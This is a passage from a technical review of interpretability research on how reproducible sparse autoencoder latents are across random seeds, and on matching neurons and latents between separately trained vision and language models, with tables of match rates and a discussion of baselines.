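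The strongest latents, with half the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Per unit of energy, the weakest latents contributed about three to four times the average. These ranges are across settings and have no confidence intervals. The latents were also ranked on different text from that used to measure the cost, so some may have been stronger on the evaluation text than their group suggests. Still, both studies suggest that mismatch between seeds is concentrated in latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

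Weak latents affect a simple count of matches much more than an energy-weighted score. If half of the latents match and those latents carry 90% of the energy, both numbers are worth reporting. Rarity doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than the ones present in every SAE.

### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

An unstable latent might represent something that other SAEs miss, or the other SAEs might cover the same region of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared regions by calculating the effective rank of each set of decoder directions:

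effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k ln q_k)

Here q_k is the k-th singular value of the set, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Each singular value measures how far the set extends along one of several perpendicular axes. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while a 90:10 split gives 1.38, because the set lies mostly along one axis.

For sets of equal size, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full dimension for unstable latents and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable region is the same in every SAE. The main axes of one SAE's unstable set covered about as much of another SAE's unstable set as that second SAE's own axes did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE also worked almost as well on the others.

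This is good evidence that the instability has structure, but the shared region is large. GPT-2's activation space has 768 dimensions, so an effective rank of 0.59 corresponds to about 450 dimensions. A subspace of that size would contain 59% of a random direction's squared length on average. The result therefore doesn't show that any particular group of three or four latents in one SAE corresponds to a small group in another. Someone who claims a one-to-many match still has to test the specific latents involved.

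Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how shared structure can produce unstable latents. They defined 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. They summed eight features at a time to create activations, then trained SAEs on them from several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The subspaces spanned by those latents were still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

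The mechanism can therefore cause instability on its own, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The example is also more extreme than GPT-2, with ten features per dimension in the plane, while GPT-2's SAEs have roughly three unstable latents per effective dimension.

### SAE type, sparsity and width

The kind of SAE makes a large difference. This table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 at layer 7, all with 16,384 latents:

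| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

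HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but explained the least variance. Lower reconstruction quality doesn't fully account for their stability, because the second ReLU SAE explained almost as much variance as the first TopK SAE, and its unstable share was about a ninth as large. However, it needed almost three times as many active latents.

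Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Both studies found that TopK SAEs become less reproducible as k rises.

The effect of width is less consistent. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs on Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries overlapped less. Between widths of 16,384 and 65,536, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 68% to 51% in Gemma-2-2B at layer 18 but rose from 34% to 39% in GPT-2 at layer 4. In Pythia-160M at layer 7, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. A general formula for adjusting a baseline from one width to another would therefore be unreliable.

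### The amount of training data

Longer training makes SAEs more reproducible, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied much smaller amounts of data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, where BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch:

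| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner by encoder and decoder | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent counts as shared if both cosines also exceed 0.7. After 5 million tokens, most BatchTopK latents already had a consistent partner in the reference SAE, but hardly any pointed in nearly the same direction. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 17% of latents were shared. An SAE may therefore reconstruct well while its latents are still far from settled.

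These runs probably don't measure differences between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With thousands of latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, the match rates are probably higher than they would be between independent runs.

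### Dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger SAE merely describes the same information in finer detail or captures things that a smaller one misses. They trained eight SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger to smaller ones. They call this SAE stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one.
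2. If it is below 0.7, label the latent "novel" and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, label it a "reconstruction latent" and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE above the cut-off.
4. Swap each linked group as a whole, so that the larger SAE's latents replace their counterparts.

The swap matters because adding a reconstruction latent on its own counts the same information twice. If the smaller SAE already represents the word "with" at the correct strength of 1, adding an identical latent raises the total to 2. This error is as large as if the SAE had left the word out.

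Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the method, report what happened when they added each latent from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768:

| | Reconstruction error fell | Reconstruction error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so it had left out information that the larger one captures. One of these latents fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35.

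The cut-off separates the two kinds of latent only roughly, since nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. A low cosine doesn't prove that a latent carries new information, because an even mixture of three perpendicular directions would also fall below 0.7. It is therefore important to check the change in error as well.

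Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that each combines several of those smaller-SAE latents. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. It represented each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

The latent for "Einstein", for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Many latents in large SAEs can therefore be broken down into simpler parts.

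However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction may be specific to Einstein. The model also may not use these parts as building blocks. For example, the latent for rugby includes a part for references to Ireland, which could just be because the two topics occur together in text.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width is likely to give a unique, complete and atomic dictionary. In a comparison between models, a latent can therefore lack a counterpart simply because the other SAE was too narrow to include it. A single latent in either SAE can also match several in the other, because a larger SAE may both split and combine a smaller one's latents.

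### Training SAEs to agree

Some researchers try to reduce the mismatch at its source. According to Suvorikova and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that consistency between runs should be a primary target when evaluating SAEs. This is reasonable for anyone who treats individual latents as scientific findings, but some easy ways of achieving consistency mean very little.

The easiest way to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agree is to train them from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this contributed to another group's success in matching latents between layers. Because SAEs can agree due to shared arbitrary choices, a useful method has to increase agreement between independent runs.

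Fel and colleagues (2025) developed the archetypal SAE, which ties its latents to reference points derived from the training data, called archetypes, and tested it on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text, so its value for language models is still uncertain.

*C²R* (2026) adds a term to SAE training that encourages consistency across samples, to reduce splitting and absorption. In five runs with different seeds on Gemma-2-2B, it had the best scores for absorption and for redundancy (how similar the latents within one SAE are to each other), and the scores varied little. But this only shows that the scores are reproducible. Five SAEs could all have low redundancy without sharing any latents, so matching latents between the runs would test more directly whether they learned the same features.

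Gerasimov and colleagues had more success with pooling:

1. Train several SAEs from different seeds and pool their latents.
2. Drop any latent that has a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool.
3. Keep the 16,384 latents that reappear most often across the SAEs.
4. Use them to start a new SAE, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average description score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its scores on two tests of removing specific information fell slightly. The improvement in stability is partly due to the method selecting latents that recur. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling is probably the best current option for someone who needs a stable dictionary of one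 model, but it requires training several SAEs first.

### Using the same model as a baseline

A match rate between two models is hard to interpret without the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model. Suppose 45% of the latents in model A's SAE have a counterpart in model B's, while two SAEs of A share 70% of their latents and two SAEs of B share 50%. The rate between models is only 5 percentage points below the lower of the two within-model rates, so most of the mismatch could come from the SAEs rather than from features of A that are missing from B.

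A fair baseline takes the following steps:

1. Train several SAEs on each model from different seeds. Use the same SAE type, width, sparsity and amount of data as in the main comparison. For published SAEs, check that the seeds really differ.
2. Match SAEs within A, within B and between A and B with exactly the same procedure. If the comparison between models uses co-activation on aligned text, the baseline must use it too, even though decoder cosines would be available within one model.
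3. Report all three rates, both as a simple count and weighted by energy. For transport costs, also report the cost of comparing an SAE with itself, which isn't always zero.
4. Repeat the comparison with SAEs of randomly initialised versions of the models, to see how much agreement arises without any learning.
5. If the SAEs differ in width, or the models differ a lot in size, also match SAEs of different widths within each model.

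Uncertainty estimates should account for the choice of seeds as well as the choice of text. For the difference between topics in TinyStories-1M, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the standard error from the choice of five seeds was about twice that from the choice of documents (0.0038 against 0.0018). Five SAEs give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore left out one SAE at a time and recalculated the result.

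Computing time may limit the choice of method. EleutherAI reports that a single one-to-one assignment with about 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. Looking up nearest counterparts takes much less computation, and both seed studies found that it gives nearly the same matches within one model.

Overall match rates can still hide real differences between models, because two unstable dictionaries will match poorly whether or not the models share features. Looking separately at latents that are stable within their own model helps address this. A latent that appears in nearly every SAE trained on model A but in none trained on model B is a much better candidate for a real difference than one that appears in a single SAE.

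Identifying such latents takes more than a few seeds. A latent with a 0.75 probability of reappearing in any other SAE has a 32% chance of appearing in all four others when five SAEs are trained, but only a 0.4% chance of appearing in all 19 others when 20 are trained.

Claims about groups of latents need their own baseline. If three latents in B together seem to match one latent in A, the same search should be repeated between two SAEs of A, using groups of the same size. If groups of three match single latents just as well within A, the one-to-many pattern is not evidence that the two models divide the feature differently.

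## What comparisons of separately trained models have found

Several groups have matched neurons or SAE latents between separately trained models. Their main results range from about 1% of units shared to "most". To judge a result, readers need to know what share of the units matched at all, whether the researchers counted or discarded one-to-many groups, and whether they compared a model with itself as a baseline.

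### Neurons in vision models

Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for units that recur across eight vision models. Five of these models take images as input and three generate them, and they differ in architecture and training goal. The method works as follows:

1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the generators and record how strongly each of its units responds at each position in each image.
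2. Run the same images through a model that takes images as input, and record its units in the same way.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of units, over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five nearest neighbours.
5. Repeat this for each of the other input models, and keep the generator units that have a partner in all of them.
6. Group generator units that are also near neighbours of each other within the generator.

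Each dataset typically yielded about 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photos, these included the fish, a person's head and hand, contours and skin tone.

The method can't measure how much the models share, and Dravid and colleagues don't report what fraction of units matched. Fifty concepts is a small number compared with the thousands of channels in a network like ResNet50, but step 5 drops any concept that even one model lacks, so concepts shared by only some of the models aren't counted. However, the neighbour rule has no minimum correlation, so some of the pairs could be weak. The matches also come from narrow sets of images, such as a single dog breed, and might not hold on other images. In one example, matched units in two models both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible.

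Step 6 counts mainly groups of near-duplicates. It would tend to miss the pieces of a split unit because they rarely fire together.

The matched units carry usable information. When the researchers searched for generator inputs that reproduce a given photograph, also requiring the matched units to agree raised a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The researchers suspect that the matches mainly help with the image's layout.

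The method failed on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) nevertheless gives examples of Rosetta neurons shared by diffusion transformers and image classifiers trained with text. It also gives examples from language models of up to 14 billion parameters, in the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. These examples show that matching neurons exist across a wide range of models, but not how common they are.

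### Neurons in language models with different seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the share of neurons that correspond across models. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models of the same size that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

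The highest of many correlations is large partly by chance, so they subtracted a control:

excess correlation = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated neuron)

The "rotated neurons" are random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. They carry nearly the same information as the original neurons, but their individual directions are arbitrary. A high excess therefore means that the other model has a matching neuron, not just matching information somewhere in the layer.

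Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they had too few model sizes to test this.

They acknowledge that no principled cut-off exists, and this one excludes many one-to-many matches. Suppose a neuron splits into three equal pieces in every other model. Its best correlation with any single piece is then about 0.58, and subtracting a control of 0.1 leaves an excess of 0.48. The neuron would not count as universal, even though its pieces together reproduce it perfectly.

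Superposition probably explains more of the mismatch. Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect if each detects one thing. Many respond to a particular word or letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as sums of many unrelated features tend to do.

Universal neurons often have near-duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker that begins a text. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, so the researchers favour two explanations. The duplicates may be noisy copies that the model averages, or they may all respond to one common feature while each also responds to different rare features. In the second case, even highly correlated neurons in different models would match only partially, because the common feature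 largely determines the correlation. The researchers recorded only each neuron's nearest counterpart, so they didn't count groups across models.

Universal neurons are few, but *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling them significantly increased the prediction loss of five GPT-2 models. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training remained universal at later stages.

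### Pairing latents and comparing their geometry

Lan and colleagues compare SAE latents instead of neurons. They propose that latents are arranged similarly in different models, which they call analogous feature universality. To test this, they pair latents by activation correlation, then check whether the decoder directions of the paired latents have a similar geometry. The models in each comparison use the same tokenizer, so the tokens already line up.

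The second stage uses two scores:

- SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation. It then looks for weighted sums of one model's coordinates that correlate with weighted sums of the other's across the paired latents, and averages the best correlations.
- RSA (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two latents within each model. It then checks whether the two models rank these distances in the same order.

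For example, suppose the distances between the latents for "king", "queen" and "banana" are 0.5 (king–queen), 1.3 (queen–banana) and 1.4 (king–banana) in one model, and 0.7, 1.4 and 1.5 in the other. The three distances have the same order in both models, so the RSA score is 1.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the paired latents scored 0.70 by SVCCA but only 0.195 by RSA. Much of this gap is probably because SVCCA largely ignores stretching and skewing as well as rotation, so it gives high scores more easily.

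As a control, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and recomputed both scores. For these two layers, the shuffled pairs averaged 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA. Nearly all comparisons scored higher than the control, except those with the first layer. The pairing therefore carries information about the geometry, but the control only rules out that the pairs are unrelated, and a large set of loosely related pairs could also pass it.

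### What the filters remove

The scores apply only to the pairs that survive several filters. Lan and colleagues drop a pair if:

- its correlation is below 0.1
- either latent has punctuation, a space, a line break or an end-of-text marker among its five strongest tokens
- the two latents share no keyword among their five strongest tokens
- several latents in one SAE have the same partner in the other

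The reason given for the punctuation filter is sensible. A model may use a punctuation mark to store information about the preceding words, so one latent might fire on exclamation marks that follow a name and another on exclamation marks that follow a word about food. Correlation could pair these latents merely because both fire on exclamation marks.

The last filter removes the many-to-one pairs. The table shows how many latents it affects, as a share of the whole dictionary:

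| Layers compared | Pairs before removing many-to-one | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 8,170 (25%) | 4,796 (15%) |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 26,578 (81%) | 5,853 (18%) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 4,214 (26%) | 3,553 (22%) |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 2 | 8,647 (53%) | 3,829 (23%) |

The filter therefore discards between 16% and 78% of the pairs in these examples. Some of the discarded pairs may reflect real one-to-many matches, in which several narrow latents in one model share a broad counterpart in the other. Others may contain latents that have no good counterpart and are all matched to the same one by default, which a minimum correlation of 0.1 would easily allow. The published counts don't distinguish these two cases, so they can't show how common one-to-many matches are.

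The surviving pairs aren't all one-to-one matches either, because when a latent in one model is split into several in the other, a nearest-counterpart lookup records only one of them. Lan and colleagues leave mapping one latent to many for future work.

Many-to-one pairs were removed because this slightly raised most of the scores. The effect was large in one case, where the SVCCA score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m rose from 0.03 to 0.35. A very low score can therefore result from how the pairs were selected, so it isn't good evidence that the geometry differs.

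The samples were also small. The Pythia comparisons used 30,000 tokens for dictionaries of 32,768 latents, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times. Tripling the sample gave similar geometry scores, but this doesn't show that individual rare latents were paired correctly.

### Baselines for the geometry scores

Lan and colleagues ran several same-model comparisons, but none matches the set-up of their main results. Two SAEs of Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at the same layer, well below the best scores between different models. However, they trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, while EleutherAI trained the SAEs in the main comparison on about 8 billion. In a one-layer TinyStories model, two seeds scored 0.94. The baseline for the main results could lie almost anywhere between 0.376 and 0.94.

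The control with an untrained model has a similar problem. When the researchers compared an SAE of Pythia-70m with one of a randomised copy, only 1% of pairs survived the filters. They also trained these SAEs on the smaller dataset, and such SAEs typically kept only 2–4% of pairs even between trained models, so 2–4% is a fairer baseline than the usual 20–30%. The geometry scores were also very low for the randomised copy, which is some evidence that the similarity comes from what the models learned.

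Even between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, the filters removed about half of the latent pairs. The remaining pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.84.

### Groups of latents with related meanings

Lan and colleagues also scored smaller sets of latents, each about a single topic. They selected these latents by checking whether a latent's five strongest tokens included words from a list, such as "joy" or "grief" for emotions. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The averages for shuffled pairs are in brackets.

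| Topic | Pairs (Pythia) | Score (Pythia) | Pairs (Gemma) | Score (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |

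All of these except countries in Gemma scored higher than the shuffled pairs at the usual significance level. Sets of latents on one topic also scored higher than randomly selected sets of the same size.

However, the random sets weren't made up of well-correlated pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a shared topic from that of good pairing. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing with equally well-correlated pairs on mixed topics, but didn't run this test. Word lists are also a rough way to pick latents. For example, the most common "emotion" word in both Pythia models was "free", which often has nothing to do with emotions.

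*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It also compared two ways of pairing latents. One repeatedly takes the most correlated pair in which neither latent has a partner yet, and the other lets several latents share a partner. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73 with unique partners and 0.69 with shared ones, and the shuffled pairs never averaged above 0.034.

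Sharing partners therefore barely changes the overall score. But the score counts each shared pair as a separate match and doesn't measure whether several latents together represent what one latent represents. Son and colleagues don't report what share of latents have a good counterpart. They averaged some results over five runs, but they used published SAEs throughout, so the small variation between runs doesn't show how much the results depend on the SAEs' random seeds.

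Son and colleagues then merged pairs of topics. "Emotion and time" scored 0.62 and "nature and people" scored 0.63, while "country and people" scored 0.03. They suggest that models encode topics in similar ways if the topics naturally go together. The evidence for this is weak because the low score comes from a different pair of layers than the high ones. The low score is also below the average for shuffled pairs (0.13), although unrelated geometry should score about the same as shuffled pairs. It seems at least as likely that the scores differ because scores for small sets are unstable.

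### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative comparison so far, because it measures how much mismatch the SAEs and the random seeds cause. (This team is not the one that proposed matching subspaces in 2018.) The paper compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer.

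They trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer, 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer, over a million tokens. These highest correlations averaged 0.68, with more than 55% above 0.7 and more than 25% above 0.95.

To find out how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to the architecture, they ran the same search in two easier settings: between SAEs of the same Pythia model with different SAE seeds, and between Pythia and a second Pythia model trained from another seed. They also repeated everything with TopK SAEs and with larger models. These are the average best correlations:

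| Setting | Same Pythia, new SAE seed | Pythia with another model seed | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter models | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main comparison, the average is 0.319 below a perfect score. Changing the SAE's seed accounts for 0.194 of that gap (61%), changing the model's seed adds 0.081 (25%), and changing the architecture adds 0.044 (14%). These shares are rough because the effects may not simply add up. But most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba would probably also appear between two SAEs of the same model.

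A further control used a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Its average best correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the matches.

The search gives different results depending on which model it starts from. Starting from Mamba's latents, the average best correlation with Pythia was 0.74, higher than in the other direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to Mamba having more layers with simple latents, which match more easily. For a third architecture, RWKV, the average was 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV but only 0.49 from RWKV to Pythia. Similarity to a transformer therefore varies a good deal between architectures, and an average taken in only one direction can hide this variation.

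### Looking for features that only one architecture has

Averages don't show which features differ, so Wang and colleagues took each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia model. The two correlations differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, and the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of them.

The subtraction is useful because some latents are hard to match in any model. Latents that fire on a single token often had correlations near 1, while those for abstract themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can follow the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Latents with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o rated the latents' complexity, and its ratings agreed only loosely with those of human experts.

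Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture. A strongly negative difference could mean that Mamba lacks a feature, but a low score could also mean that the models represent the same theme with different emphasis. With only one other Pythia seed for comparison, a difference of −0.2 could be ordinary variation. Comparing several seeds would show how much the scores of individual latents normally vary.

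Some pairs with intermediate scores look like parts of one-to-many matches. In one example, a Pythia latent fires on "in" before places, while its closest Mamba latent fires on "in" before places and times. Their correlation is 0.68. If the Mamba latent splits cleanly into Pythia latents, this one has about 46% of its energy (0.68²), and Pythia should have another latent for "in" before times. Wang and colleagues didn't search for such groups. They matched each Pythia latent to one Mamba latent, allowed any number of Pythia latents to share the same match, and didn't report how many did.

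### Models of different languages

Separately trained models of different languages would be a harder test, because their training data has less in common. *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes training SAEs on a set of monolingual models with the same architecture and matching the latents by activation correlation, but it gives no results. Correlation requires a common input, so researchers would have to give the models translations of the same text and decide which words correspond.

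### The studies side by side

| Study | Units and models | Share matched | One-to-many groups | Same-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dravid and colleagues | Channels and neurons in eight vision models | Not reported (about 50 concepts per dataset) | Near-duplicates grouped, splits not tested | No |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models with different seeds | 1–4% with excess correlation above 0.5 | Not counted across models | Not needed for SAE noise, since neurons require no SAE |
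| Lan and colleagues | SAE latents in pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models | Usually 10–30% after all filters | Discarded in the main results | Yes, but with SAEs unlike those in the main results |
| Son and colleagues | SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | Not reported | Shared partners allowed in one version, groups not tested | No |
| Wang and colleagues | SAE latents in Pythia and Mamba | Over 55% with a correlation above 0.7 | Shared partners allowed but not counted | Yes |

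These studies provide evidence about how many units in one model have a close individual counterpart in another. They did not measure how often a group of units in one model has the same function as a single unit in another. The feature represented by an unmatched unit could be split among several units in the other model, represented in a rotated basis, or missing.

### Why the results seem to disagree

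The largest gap is between the 1–4% of neurons that matched in Gurnee and colleagues' study and the more than 55% of latents that matched in Wang and colleagues'. The main cause is the kind of unit compared. When Wang and colleagues compared neurons in Pythia with their nearest equivalent in Mamba, the average best correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.68 for latents. The cut-offs in the two studies are similarly strict, because a correlation of 0.7 is about 0.5 above the random control for latents. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap either, since Gurnee and colleagues' models differed only in their seed, which should have made matching easier.

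Part of the latents' advantage may not come from anything the models learned. Many of the best matches are latents for single tokens, and SAEs of untrained models learn such latents too. Wang and colleagues didn't run their comparison on an untrained model, so it's unclear how many of the matches above 0.95 depend on training.

Lan and colleagues' 10–30% also looks low compared with Wang and colleagues' 55%, even though both studies include Pythia-160M. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Lan and colleagues searched one layer at a time and dropped pairs that shared a partner or fired on punctuation, while Wang and colleagues searched all layers and dropped no pairs. However, Lan and colleagues accepted correlations as low as 0.1, which would raise their percentage. The two percentages measure different things, so the studies don't contradict each other.

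The same caution applies to comparisons within one model. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, while Wang and colleagues report an average best correlation of 0.81 between seeds for the same model. The 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on their directions, but the 0.81 is an average of activation correlations. The SAEs behind these figures also differ. With TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose used, Wang and colleagues' average falls to 0.73.

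Which layers of two models are most similar depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found the highest correlations in early layers, while Lan and colleagues and Son and colleagues found the most similar geometry in the middle layers. Son and colleagues' results show both patterns for the same two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. After filtering, the activation correlation between layer 2 of each model was among the highest of any pair of layers, but SVCCA scores in the early layers were only about 0.35, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 in the middle. Early latents can therefore fire on the same tokens in both models without having the same arrangement of directions.

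## Fitting a map or training one dictionary for several models

Matching latents after training is noisy because each SAE's latents depend partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. These choices probably explain most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba. To avoid training a second SAE independently, researchers can fit a map between two models' activation spaces and use it to transfer one SAE, or they can train a single dictionary on several models at once. Both methods remove seed differences from the comparison, but they also impose some correspondence between the models.

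### Fitting an affine map

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted two such maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B:

- up(x) = xP + p
- down(y) = yQ + q

Here x is A's residual-stream activation at one layer and y is B's activation on the same token. Training minimises the squared error of up(x) as a prediction of y and of down(y) as a prediction of x. It also penalises round-trip error, so that each map roughly undoes the other. The models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokenizer.

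Chen and colleagues tested the maps with model stitching. They ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activation into the other model's activation space, and ran the other model's remaining layers to predict the next token. The table gives the next-token loss (lower is better).

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
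| Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

With the map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the combined model predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the other two families, the combined models do worse than either original. Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a weak form of universality. That seems fair, but the Gemma figures show that a linear map can miss a lot even within one family.

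### What the map transfers

The maps can carry a whole SAE from A to B. One maps B's activation down to A's space, runs A's SAE there and maps the reconstruction back up. All the steps before and after the SAE's activation rule are affine, so they combine into a new SAE for B. If A's SAE has encoder W_e, encoder offset b_e, decoder W_d and decoder offset b_d, the new one has:

- encoder QW_e, with offset qW_e + b_e
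- decoder W_dP, with offset b_dP + p

A latent with decoder direction d in A therefore gets the direction dP in B. This gives every latent exactly one counterpart, whether or not B represents the feature along a single direction.

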